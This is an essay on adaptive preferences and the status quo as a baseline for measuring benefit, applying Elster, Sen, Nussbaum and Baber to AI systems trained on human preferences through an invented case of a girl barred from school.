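# Adaptive preferences and the status quo as a baseline for AI benefit

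## Preferences, baselines and the measurement of benefit

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may say that she never wanted schooling, and mean it. Some authors narrow the term to preferences that are also bad for the person or were formed under injustice. The social theorist Jon Elster took the fable of the fox and the sour grapes as his model. He, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued from such cases that satisfied preferences are a poor measure of how well someone is doing.

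The argument about adaptive preferences began as a criticism of economics and of theories of well-being. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers train most AI systems on human preferences, and the systems then take people's current circumstances as the starting point for helping them. If deprivation has shaped what someone wants, a system that gives it to her may help keep her deprived.

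### Preferences and well-being

A preference is a comparison of options that takes into account everything that matters to the person. Someone who prefers a market stall to factory work ranks the stall higher overall. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that this is what "preference" means, and should mean, in economics. Observers identify preferences in different ways. A stated preference is one the person reports, in a survey or by rating something. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from her choices. An informed preference is what she would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning, which observers have to construct because they cannot observe it.

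What people say they value often differs from what they choose. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) connects this to what psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap, and notes that a person's surroundings may stop her from acting on her values. Her choices show only how she ranks the options she can obtain, which are called her feasible set. If a man eats rice every day in a village that sells nothing else, his choices don't show whether he prefers rice to bread. Hausman goes further and calls the whole theory of revealed preference untenable.

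Preference satisfaction is the view that a person is better off to the extent that the world is as she prefers it. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) explains that a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The simplest version of the view counts the preferences people actually have. Other versions count only preferences that meet some standard of information and consistency. Fumagalli calls preferences that meet such a standard perfectly "ideal", and calls those based on the accurate information and considered judgement that real people can manage "informed". He defends the informed version.

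The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that economists had a practical reason to adopt the view, since choices can be observed, while pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between them. Cost-benefit analysis still infers people's preferences from what they would pay for something, and measures welfare by the satisfaction of those preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

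One can accept the objection and still use preferences, by treating them as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. They are good evidence if people are trying to benefit themselves and judge well what benefits them. The choice between these views matters a great deal once preferences adapt. If preferences are evidence, adaptation makes them an unreliable measure of welfare, just as a thermometer left in the sun gives a bad reading of the air temperature. If welfare consists in satisfying actual preferences, a person who has stopped wanting what she cannot have really is better off for it, and her preferences still measure her welfare accurately.

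### Yardstick and baseline

Calling something a benefit requires a standard for what counts as better and a baseline to compare it against. Each can go wrong, as an invented case shows.

Meera, a girl, rates three ways of spending her days from 0 to 10, giving study 9, a market stall 5 and housework 4. Then the authorities bar her from school. After years of housework, she gives study 4, the stall 5 and housework 6. Someone now proposes to open the school to her. Compared with housework, the same school place is worth 9 − 4 = +5 by her first ratings and 4 − 6 = −2 by her second.

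That is a change of yardstick. The baseline can move as well, from the housework she does now to the schooling she would have had without the ban:

| Option | First ratings, compared with housework | First ratings, compared with schooling | Second ratings, compared with housework | Second ratings, compared with schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | +5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Market stall | +1 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
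| Housework | 0 | −5 | 0 | +2 |

A charity that sets Meera up with a stall has, by the first ratings, either done her some good or left her with less than half the gain she lost, depending only on the baseline. The +2 at the bottom right is the strangest entry, because it means that the ban made her better off, as measured by the preferences she formed under it.

(The subtractions assume that a step from 4 to 5 is as large as a step from 8 to 9. That is a lot to ask of one person's ratings on one day, and more to ask of ratings made years apart. The reversal does not need the assumption, though. Study falls from first place to last, and housework rises from last to first.)

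Formal work on harm also needs both preferences and a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm and benefit of an action using a utility function U, which represents the user's preferences, and a default action, which serves as the baseline. Benefit is the amount by which the user does better than she would have under the default, and harm is the amount by which she does worse. Each is averaged separately over the possible outcomes, so gains in one case do not cancel losses in another.

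Their medical example shows why harm should be counted separately. A disease kills half of those who get it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is also 80%. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because one in ten patients would have lived without it but dies.

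Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus the expected utility of the default. The default's expected utility is the same for every action, so a system that simply maximises expected utility will choose the same action whether the baseline is the status quo or something else. The baseline starts to affect choices when the system gives harm extra weight, for instance by maximising U − λh, where h is the harm and λ, the harm aversion, is above zero.

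Suppose Meera still holds her first ratings, and an assistant could help her apply for a school place. Half the time she gets in, which she rates 9. Half the time her family punishes her for trying, leaving her with a life she rates 2. The average is 5.5, against 4 for staying at home. With λ = 2 and housework as the baseline, applying carries an expected harm of 1 and scores 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, which is below 4, so the assistant advises her to stay. With schooling as the baseline and the same λ, staying scores 4 − 10 = −6 and applying scores 5.5 − 7 = −1.5, so it advises her to apply. Meera's preferences have not adapted in this example, so the advice to stay is due only to the choice of housework as the baseline.

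The choice of baseline therefore needs a defence. One account of harm and benefit compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account but argues against it. In one of his cases, a darts player can win $1,000 by hitting one board or $100 by hitting another. If she had missed the first board, she would have hit a thin ring around it worth $1,200; if she had missed the second, she would have won nothing. The account therefore counts winning the $1,000 as a harm and winning the $100 as a benefit. Anyone comparing options by their benefits should use the same baseline for all of them.

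In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman tests several possible baselines. The person's earlier state fails as a baseline because a doctor who slows a disease helps the patient even though the patient is still getting worse. What the agent would otherwise have done fails when the alternative is even worse, since a man who chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered still harms that person. The least that morality requires fails because people are sometimes obliged to do harm, as when a parent must throw a rock at an attacking dog. Immerman settles on a comparison with doing nothing at all to the person.

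Most of these baselines are the same for Meera. She was doing housework before the assistant acted, and she would still be doing it if the assistant did something else or nothing. Only the moral baseline could be schooling, and only if somebody owes her a school place. Immerman holds that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, and one could say the same of leaving Meera at home. That answer is coherent, but it would give no guidance to a system whose only safeguard is a rule against harm.

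*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) does not fix the default against which harm is measured. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if receiving a tip is the default, but not otherwise. On this analysis, reasonable people can disagree about which default is right. The same difficulty arises for machines that reason about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision only relative to a baseline decision.

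Governments face the same choice whenever they appraise a policy. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraisal, uses "business as usual" as its baseline, meaning what to expect if current arrangements continue. It cautions that things still happen under business as usual, since people and public bodies go on pursuing their aims, and that officials should avoid setting its value to zero. The advice about zero applies to Meera, because readers who see only "+5" can't tell whether she starts from a tolerable life or a wretched one.

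### How AI systems obtain preferences

Developers of language models rely mostly on stated preferences. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it as the most prominent way of fitting AI to preferences. Li lists variants in which another AI system supplies the judgements or developers train directly on the comparisons.

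The raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such answers measure whether an output is good of its kind, not whether it is good for the user's life as a whole. A reward model is unlikely to contain Meera's 4, 5 and 6. Her preferences would reach the system through what she asks for, and its training would affect how readily it takes her request at face value.

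The other route is to infer preferences from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. The common assumption is that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes err, with the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If we treat Meera's ratings as utilities and set β to 1, she chooses school over housework about 99% of the time under her first ratings and about 12% under her second. The program uses the same model to estimate utilities from observed choices.

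It can only do so if she gets the offer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes two points against relying on behaviour: many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices that people actually face. During the ban, Meera cannot choose school, and her days of housework are as consistent with a 9 for study as with a 4. A program that accounts for the ban should conclude nothing about study from those days, while one that ignores it will infer a preference for housework that she may not have.

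### Two sets of ratings, two assistants

Suppose the ban ends and Meera gets an AI assistant. If the assistant works from her first ratings, it puts school at the top, brings up enrolment even if she does not, and looks for help with the fees. If it works from her second ratings, it counts enrolment as a loss of 2 and leaves school off the list. It also ranks the stall below housework and focuses on making the housework lighter. Meera may well thank it for this, but Gabriel worries about this second assistant, which would be acting on "data that is heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

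Meera's first ratings don't settle what would benefit her now. She made them as a girl, before she had run a household, and school is different for a grown woman than for a child. She also no longer wants to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on a desire theory, only desires a person actually has can make something good for her. Giving her what she would want only if she knew more relies on some other standard of benefit, with her hypothetical desires as a guide to it. A desire she has dropped seems to have much the same status. An assistant that enrols Meera for the sake of her younger self should therefore give her a reason other than what she wants.

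The second ratings have the advantage of being current, and some of the change may be learning, since she may have found that she likes running a house. But she formed them while the school was shut to her, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when preferences adapt to oppressive conditions, the new ones are in no sense more informed or rational than the old. The second ratings therefore don't have more authority just because they are later.

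Averaging the two sets of ratings does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the weights. If the first ratings get a weight w and the second get 1 − w, school beats housework when 5w − 2(1 − w) is above zero, or when w is above 2/7. Equal weights would favor school, but the ratings provide no basis for choosing equal weights.

More information might help, and sometimes it clearly would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, trained as a monk from early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. He may change his mind if he sees the kitchen and the garden. Meera may be like him, or she may visit the school, understand what it offers, and still give it a 4. That 4 might be a settled judgement or the deepest effect of the ban, and we couldn't tell which from the rating alone. Gabriel notes that full information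 and sound reasoning are compatible with almost any aim, including harmful ones, and that anyone who corrects a person's preferences is no longer just observing them.

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether preferences adapt. Psychologists can test this, and surveys of deprived people provide relevant evidence, though Meera's ratings could also have changed simply because she grew up. The second is whether an AI system that uses adapted preferences entrenches disadvantage, meaning it makes an existing distribution of options last longer than it otherwise would. That depends on the system as much as on the person. An assistant that tells every user about the open school may entrench nothing even if all their preferences have adapted, while the harm-averse assistant kept Meera at home even though her preferences had not adapted. The third is what could replace current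 preferences as the standard of benefit. One candidate is a guaranteed minimum of capabilities, the real freedoms to do and be certain things. This standard would have to determine what an assistant should do for a woman who has the school open to her and, fully aware of this, says she would rather stay at home.

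## The argument of Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum would all deny that Meera's contentment at home shows that she is doing well, but for different reasons, which later writers often conflate. Elster objects to how she came to prefer housework, Sen to treating her wants as a measure of how her life is going, and Nussbaum largely to what she has stopped wanting. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not apply to the other two.

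### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster asks utilitarians, who judge policies by how far they satisfy people's wants, why this should be the test of justice when those wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". In his example, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If someone then shares out the grapes and gives the fox none, the utilitarian sees no loss, since the fox did not want any. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes because it expected to get none, so its not wanting them can hardly justify leaving it out.

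In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, where he first made the argument, Elster adds that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism. John Rawls's theory of justice counts basic resources instead of satisfaction, but it still needs preferences to compare two bundles of resources when each contains more of something than the other. According to the preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and a rule of satisfying wants would give no guidance.

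### Telling adaptation from its neighbours

Adaptation in Elster's sense is a causal process that takes place "behind my back". People find it hard to live with wanting a great deal that they cannot have, and some drive relieves the tension by lowering their opinion of whatever is out of reach, without any decision on their part. Elster spends much of the essay distinguishing this process from others that resemble it.

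Learning is the hardest to separate from adaptation. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have found out what city life offers, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to send him back to the country. If he learned, he will still prefer the city, and his opinion deserves extra weight because he knows both lives. If he adapted, he will soon prefer the country again, and his preferences are no guide to where he should live because he will favour wherever he is.

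Under this test, the effects of long deprivation can look like learning. If Meera goes back to giving study a 9 once the school reopens, that would show she had adapted. If she still gives it a 4, she looks like someone who has learned, though she may have become so used to life without school that the school reopening doesn't change her preference. Elster sees part of this problem, since he notes that addiction also changes preferences irreversibly and does not treat irreversibility as proof of learning.

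In precommitment, people restrict their own options to suit the preferences they already have. Some couples, for example, marry so that neither can leave on a whim. In adaptation, the restriction comes first and causes the preference. Precommitment can turn into adaptation if the couple come to want the marriage only because they can't get out of it. Elster remarks that other people refuse to marry so that they can be certain their love is not an adaptation.

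Manipulation requires someone else to shape a person's desires. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme form of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that contented subjects suit their rulers, but denies that this explains why they are content. He thinks the subjects' own inability to tolerate frustration is enough to explain why they stop wanting more. If he is right, locking the door would have been enough to make Meera stop wanting to go to school, without anyone persuading her that school was not for girls.

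Stoics and Buddhists recommend deliberate character planning. A person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change her wants. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Elster expects the results to differ from those of adaptation, which tends to overshoot and to lower a person's opinion of what she cannot have, while the planner tries to think better of what she has. An unhappily married man might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might plan by learning to appreciate his wife's good points. Meera's rating for study fell by five points and her rating for housework rose by two, which looks more like adaptation. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) points out that ordinary utility theory cannot represent this difference, because it has no absolute zero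 from which to measure rises and falls. Meera's scale does have fixed ends, though we would have to assume that she used it in the same way both times.

Wishful thinking changes how someone sees their situation but not their values. An employee who misses a promotion may say that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation. Elster concedes that his own model case, the fable of the fox and the grapes, is wishful thinking in the French version, because the fox mistakenly says that the grapes are too green.

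Finally, some people want things because they can't have them. Elster's example of these counteradaptive wants is a man who prefers London when he is in Paris and Paris when he is in London. (Mongin objects that the man can move whenever he likes, so his wants depend on where he is, not on what he can get.) Such wants can be ruinous. Suppose someone has two goods in the amounts 1/2 and 3/2, and always accepts a trade that gives her more of the good she has less of. She moves to 3/4 and 1/2, then to 1/4 and 3/4, then to 3/8 and 1/4. Each trade looks like an improvement, but every two trades halve the amount she has of each good.

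A person who loses a craving like that becomes both freer and better off, whereas losing an adaptive preference may make her freer but more miserable. Elster uses this conflict between freedom and welfare against the utilitarians.

### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster would like to count only autonomous wants, but he admits that he can't define them. He can list many processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he can't promise that the remaining wants are autonomous. He does propose a test for adaptation alone. If a person wants to do something and knows that they are free to do it or not do it, then necessity has not shaped that want. He concludes that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that pass this test. Wanting to do many things that one is not free to do is also a good sign, because it shows that one's wants do not generally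 adapt to the available options.

The test is hard to apply to welfare, because people are nearly always free to turn down a good. In that case Elster offers only grounds for suspecting adaptation. A person is more likely to have adapted her preferences when she has fewer options and her favourite among all imaginable options is one of them.

He also tentatively suggests a formal condition. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when she has one set of options, and P₂ her strict preferences when she has another. There should be no x and y for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A change of options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should not reverse a preference. His example is a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would most like to be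 a guard and least like to be a prisoner.

Meera's ratings violate the condition because she used to rate study above housework and now rates it below. If she had ended up giving both a 5, she would have met the condition for that pair. She also reversed her ranking of the stall and housework, which is odder. If both were open to her all along, losing the school gave her no reason to reorder them. Years of running a house might have given her one, which suggests that she also did some learning.

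The condition can show that something went wrong between the two sets of ratings, but not which set to distrust. It can also conflict with the test of freedom. Suppose that the school has reopened, Meera knows it, and she still wants to stay at home. She is free to go or stay, so by the test of freedom, necessity has not shaped her want, but the condition still makes it suspect. Elster would presumably side with the condition, since he concludes his essay by saying that "ethics needs history". In that case, being free to do otherwise now is weak evidence that necessity did not shape a want someone formed when she was not free.

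### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Historians who ask whether it raised welfare usually look at wages, illness, deaths and employment. Elster asks what follows if it also raised people's wants, and raised them faster than it satisfied them. He compares life before industry, the industrial society that people actually got, and a possible one that spreads the benefits more widely. These invented totals meet his assumptions:

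| Society | Total satisfaction, given pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction, given industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 3 |
| Industrial | 6 | 7 |
| Industrial, with wider benefits | 7 | 9 |

Before industry, people score 10 for satisfaction and can imagine nothing better. Afterwards they score 7 and want more than they have, but would be wretched if they had to go back. A utilitarian who uses only preference rankings can't say which society to choose, because the people in each society prefer their own. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must prefer the pre-industrial society, because its score is higher.

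Elster finds this unacceptable. The new frustration comes with having wants that no longer shrink to fit what is available, and he denies that even a small loss of welfare always outweighs a gain in autonomy, however large. He says nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and he does not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either.

This is an appeal to intuition, and it will not move a utilitarian who would take the 10. It also doesn't specify how much welfare a gain in autonomy is worth. Elster himself acknowledges that the frustration might come from false hopes rather than higher wants, and a utilitarian can dismiss false hopes as irrational. His example is from *The American Soldier*, a study which found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where they had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed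 this to excessive expectations, while Elster suggests that the soldiers may have stopped adapting their preferences. Hopes and wants also strengthen each other, so he doubts that anyone can neatly divide the frustration between them.

Mongin raises a problem within Elster's theory. The industrial workers show one of Elster's signs of autonomy, because they most want something they cannot have. But they break the condition against reversals, since they once preferred the old life to the new and now prefer the new. Elster can reply that he offered two kinds of evidence and expected few people to pass the second. Even so, a condition of autonomy is not much use if his own example of liberation fails it. Mongin also finds it puzzling that pre-industrial people should have opinions about an industrial society they had never seen. That worry applies less to Meera, who knew the school before the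 ban, than to a girl who grew up without one.

### Covert influence

Elster does not fully explain why a preference that forms without a person's awareness is worse than one she forms on purpose. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to prefer, and they cannot do so if the real explanation has to stay hidden from them. Character planning is compatible with autonomy because the planner knows what she is doing. She may even use covert means, such as having an expert change her preferences without her noticing, as long as she openly decides to do it.

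On a natural reading, this suggests we could test Meera's preference by telling her that the ban may explain her 4. If the preference depended on her not knowing this, it should weaken once she knows. Telling her is more practical than locking and unlocking the school to see how her ratings change.

But the repair fills only part of the gap. Colburn explains why unconscious adaptation damages autonomy, but leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough to make a preference independent. Elster therefore still lacks a general definition of an autonomous want. The repair also doesn't deal with people who adapt knowingly. Suppose Meera reasons that the school is shut and that longing for it only hurts, so she trains herself to stop. The philosopher David Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and worries that Elster can't distinguish it from character planning. Meera's adaptation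 isn't covert, but Colburn grants that something may still be wrong with a person's situation even when nothing hidden has shaped her preferences. In Meera's case the obvious problem is that the school is shut, which an account of how preferences form doesn't really address.

### Sen on happiness, desire and choice

Sen came to the subject through the measurement of living standards. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) asks which things are valuable in themselves and how to weigh them against each other. Economists have answered both questions with utility, which they have taken to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice. Applying each of these three meanings to each question gives Sen six proposals to examine.

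His two questions can have different answers even for one person. Suppose a woman has one basket of goods this year and another next year, and in both years she ranks next year's basket higher, but she becomes harder to please. This year she gets 8 units of enjoyment from her basket and would get 10 from next year's. Next year she would get only 4 from the old basket and gets 6 from the new one. Her standard of living has risen if we use utility to rank the baskets, but it has fallen from 8 to 6 if we count the enjoyment itself.

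Sen agrees that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only valuable thing. He imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. It is hard to believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Sen's objection here is that judging well-being by utility leaves out physical condition, since we can't reliably tell from the man's happiness whether he eats enough or whether a doctor could cure him.

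His other charge is that measuring welfare by utility leaves out the person's own valuation, since being happy is not a judgement about anything. A woman can say without contradiction that she values an education, never had one, and has learned to be happy without it. Anyone who measures her welfare by her happiness ignores her opinion of her own life. I think this is the more interesting charge, because critics may accuse Sen of overriding what people say about themselves, and he can answer that utilitarians already do so.

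Desire comes closer to valuation than happiness does, since people usually desire things because they value them. But desire also depends on hope. "The defeated and the downtrodden come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people readily want. They learn to want what they have some chance of getting and, as Sen put it elsewhere, to take pleasure in small mercies. A woman who does not desire schooling may still value it as much as anyone, but be protecting herself from disappointment. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, sees a difference between Sen and Elster here, because Sen stresses that underdogs need to survive. Adapting may have been the best thing Meera could do during the ban, even if it made her wants poor evidence of how she was living.

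The problem is worst when we compare people. If Meera wants little and gets it, and a lawyer wants a great deal and gets most of it, a measure of fulfilled desire ranks Meera as better off. Economists had long worried that nobody can compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen thinks the comparison may well be possible but would mislead: "The issue is not impossibility, but distortion." Using choices instead of desires doesn't help, because people's choices are no more reliably self-interested than their preferences, and since each person makes only her own choices, observing them gives no comparison between people.

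Sen judges how well off people are by the lives they can lead with their goods, not by utility or by the goods themselves. One poor person may buy more food than another and still be worse nourished if he has a parasite and a faster metabolism. Sen calls the living conditions a person achieves her functionings, and her ability to achieve them her capabilities. He still treats her desires and choices as evidence of what she values.

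A defender of informed preferences can accept most of this. Sen appeals to what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", which sounds much like an informed preference formed with courage. Valuations may also adapt, for example if a woman has never heard anyone suggest that girls should study. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account of well-being, so the problem of adaptive preferences can arise there too. Sen has a strong case against judging people's welfare by their actual desires, but he needs a further argument against judging it by the desires they would have after reflection.

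### Nussbaum on Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum (2000) takes up those reflective desires in *Women and Human Development*, which starts from the cases of two Indian women. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases and goads the police into acting on them.

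Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for lower pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would be.

Nussbaum also describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They were not angry about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government awareness programme, they protested to the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor. They were now more discontented, so the programme might count as a failure if judged by their satisfaction.

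Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes, which she calls subjective welfarism and platonism. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, so if Jayamma accepts her wages, there is nothing to correct. Platonism holds that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them, which shows too little respect for what women like Jayamma have learned. Informed preference looks like a natural compromise.

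Nussbaum objects that people who tried to correct desires with facts and logic alone, such as the philosopher Richard Brandt, had to bring in values of their own. Brandt describes a wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread to save for old age. He calls the man's desire for money exaggerated. Nussbaum asks how he could know that without a view of how much money a person ought to want. Brandt also distrusted attitudes that people acquire only because their culture teaches them to value certain things. Nussbaum replies that excluding these attitudes would remove some snobbery and prejudice, but might also remove the aversion to cruelty and the love of free speech.

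The economist John Harsanyi sensibly left out malicious and sadistic preferences. But no amount of information makes a sadist's preference disappear. Harsanyi excluded it because he thought of society as a community of equals, which is a moral ideal.

Jayamma knew what the kiln paid men and women, and she knew who got promoted, but she lacked the idea that she had a right to equal treatment. We can call this a gap in her information only if we already hold that she has the right. The women in Andhra Pradesh are an easier case for the informed-preference theorist, because they were mistaken about their own health. Nussbaum's criticism is therefore stronger in Jayamma's case than in theirs.

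Nussbaum's list of central capabilities supplies the values that she thinks Brandt and Harsanyi brought in without acknowledging them. The list sets out which things are so important that governments should guarantee them to everyone, and therefore which lost desires are a matter for politics. Here she differs from Elster. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave that up when she saw what she could achieve. Short people give up basketball, and children stop wanting to fly like birds. She thinks these are adaptations by Elster's standard and that most of them do no harm. Giving up on political equality is different, because people have a right to it.

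Elster has a partial answer. His fox differs both from someone who stops auditioning but still thinks an opera career would have been wonderful, since she has changed her plans and kept her preference, and from someone who discovers that she sings badly, since she has learned something. But some people do talk themselves out of a childhood dream without noticing, and Elster has no way to say that this matters less than what happened to Jayamma. Nussbaum also points out that his model requires a person to have wanted the thing first. Many deprived women never did, because lifelong habit and lack of information kept the desire from forming.

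Nussbaum's list conflicts with what many women say they want, as Nussbaum (2001) accepts in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. Her main reply to the charge of paternalism is that the political goal is capability, so people may decline to use what the state guarantees. She also gives desire a limited supporting role in justifying the list. The women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not choose to go back, which gives the list some support because they have lived both ways. But people who adapt, like Elster's labourer, also approve of wherever they have ended up. The justification must therefore depend mostly on her independent argument for the list, and someone who rejects that argument can still describe Jayamma as a woman who came to accept a hard life.

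### Three answers about Meera

Later writers tend to separate Elster from Sen and Nussbaum. According to Breakey, Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, while Sen and Nussbaum object that they lead people away from objective goods and hold back progress in developing countries. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which looks at young people who rejected higher education, contrasts Elster's interest in rationalising after the fact with Sen and Nussbaum's interest in self-denial. Both descriptions are fair, but they leave out the difference between Sen, who mistrusts desire as evidence, and Nussbaum, who is prepared to say which desires a just society should not let people lose.

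Elster would ask how Meera's rating for study fell from 9 to 4. If it fell without her noticing, because wanting school had become too painful, he would not accept the 4 as a reason to keep the school shut. He would open it even if that made her restless and unhappy for a while. If she found out that she likes running a house, or deliberately taught herself to like it, he would object much less.

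Sen would ask whether she can read, whether she is healthy, and what she would value if she were not afraid of being disappointed. He could ask this without settling any of those earlier questions. He would learn something about how she copes from her 6 for housework, but he would not conclude that she was doing as well as a woman who gave the same score after being free to choose among several careers.

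Nussbaum would say that the ban was wrong whatever Meera thought of it, provided that everyone has a right to schooling. She would say the same if Meera had rated study at 0 all her life. That case is harder for Elster, because the ban would not have overturned an earlier preference. If Meera had instead talked herself out of becoming a film star, Elster would have the same complaint about her autonomy as before, but Nussbaum would probably have none.

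None of the three arguments requires anyone to force Meera to attend school. Suppose that the school is open, she knows it, and she turns down a place. Elster would still want to know how she came to refuse. Sen would count the open school as an improvement in her life, without taking her contentment as proof that the rest of it is going well. Nussbaum would accept the refusal, but if Meera still thought that the authorities had been entitled to shut her out, Nussbaum would think that Meera, like Jayamma, does not know that anyone has wronged her.

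## Objections: rational compromise, agency and disability

Nussbaum took Jayamma's silence at the brick kiln as a sign that she did not know anyone had wronged her. The philosopher Harriet Baber thinks Jayamma was being sensible, because nobody was going to promote her and getting angry would only have made her days worse. If Baber is right, Jayamma wanted a better job all along and did not have an adaptive preference.

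### Bargains

Baber (2017) begins *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* by distinguishing desires from preferences. Critics of preference satisfaction tend to think of desires as cravings, which frustrate people until they are satisfied. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose x over y given all the relevant information. Someone can have a preference without feeling anything, or even knowing that she has it. For example, a student who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit.

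As Baber reconstructs Jayamma's preferences, she would most like a better job, then her present job without outrage, then her present job with outrage. She can't have the better job, so she settles for her present one without outrage. Vasanti would rank a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second and the street last. She believed, with good reason, that only the last two were open to her. She was wrong, because when she finally left, her family went against custom and took her back.

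By these rankings, Vasanti was better off in her marriage than on the street, but still badly off, because she would much rather have had something else. Baber concludes that utilitarians should want to give such women more options rather than satisfy their preference for the least bad one. She makes the same point about her own diet. She no longer craves bread and cheese and avoids them out of habit, but she would still eat both if they did not make her gain weight, so a convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off than self-control has.

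Baber's evidence is that the women took better options when these became available. Vasanti left, and the women in Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water. Baber contrasts them with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber considers this a real change of preferences, and she suspects such changes are about as rare among poor women as among hostages.

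But Elster's theory also predicts that the fox will go for the grapes once it can reach them. He would say its desire disappeared and came back, while Baber says the preference was there throughout. Watching the fox will not settle this, because they disagree about what to call a preference. They would also want different evidence about Meera. Her second rating of 4 records what she thinks of study now. Baber would want to know what she would do if someone offered her a place, paid the fees and made sure her family did not punish her for going.

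Because Baber means informed preferences, she must also answer Nussbaum's objection that theorists pass off values as information. Baber counts ignorance of other moral codes as a lack of information. She cites a survey in which 96% of women in Rwanda said that wife-beating can be justified, and suggests that many women who answer this way are reporting the local rules without endorsing them. In Nigeria the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, which she takes as a sign that women were learning about other ways to live. But the fall is equally consistent with women having sincerely held the view and then changed their minds.

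Baber has a harder time explaining women who do not take the better option. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* considers women who still prefer subordination to men after small loans have given them access to money, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber accounts for them. Baber could answer that a loan is not worth much to a woman whose neighbours would shun her for using it independently. That may well be true, but one can always find some disadvantage that an offer did not remove. If that were enough to explain a refusal, no refusal would ever count as evidence that a preference had adapted.

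### Wants that fit the world

The philosophers Donald Bruckner and Hugh Breakey accept that people's preferences often change to fit what is possible, and ask what is wrong with that. A student who keeps failing chemistry may lose interest in medicine and come to want to teach. Hardly anyone would call her irrational or deny that teaching will benefit her.

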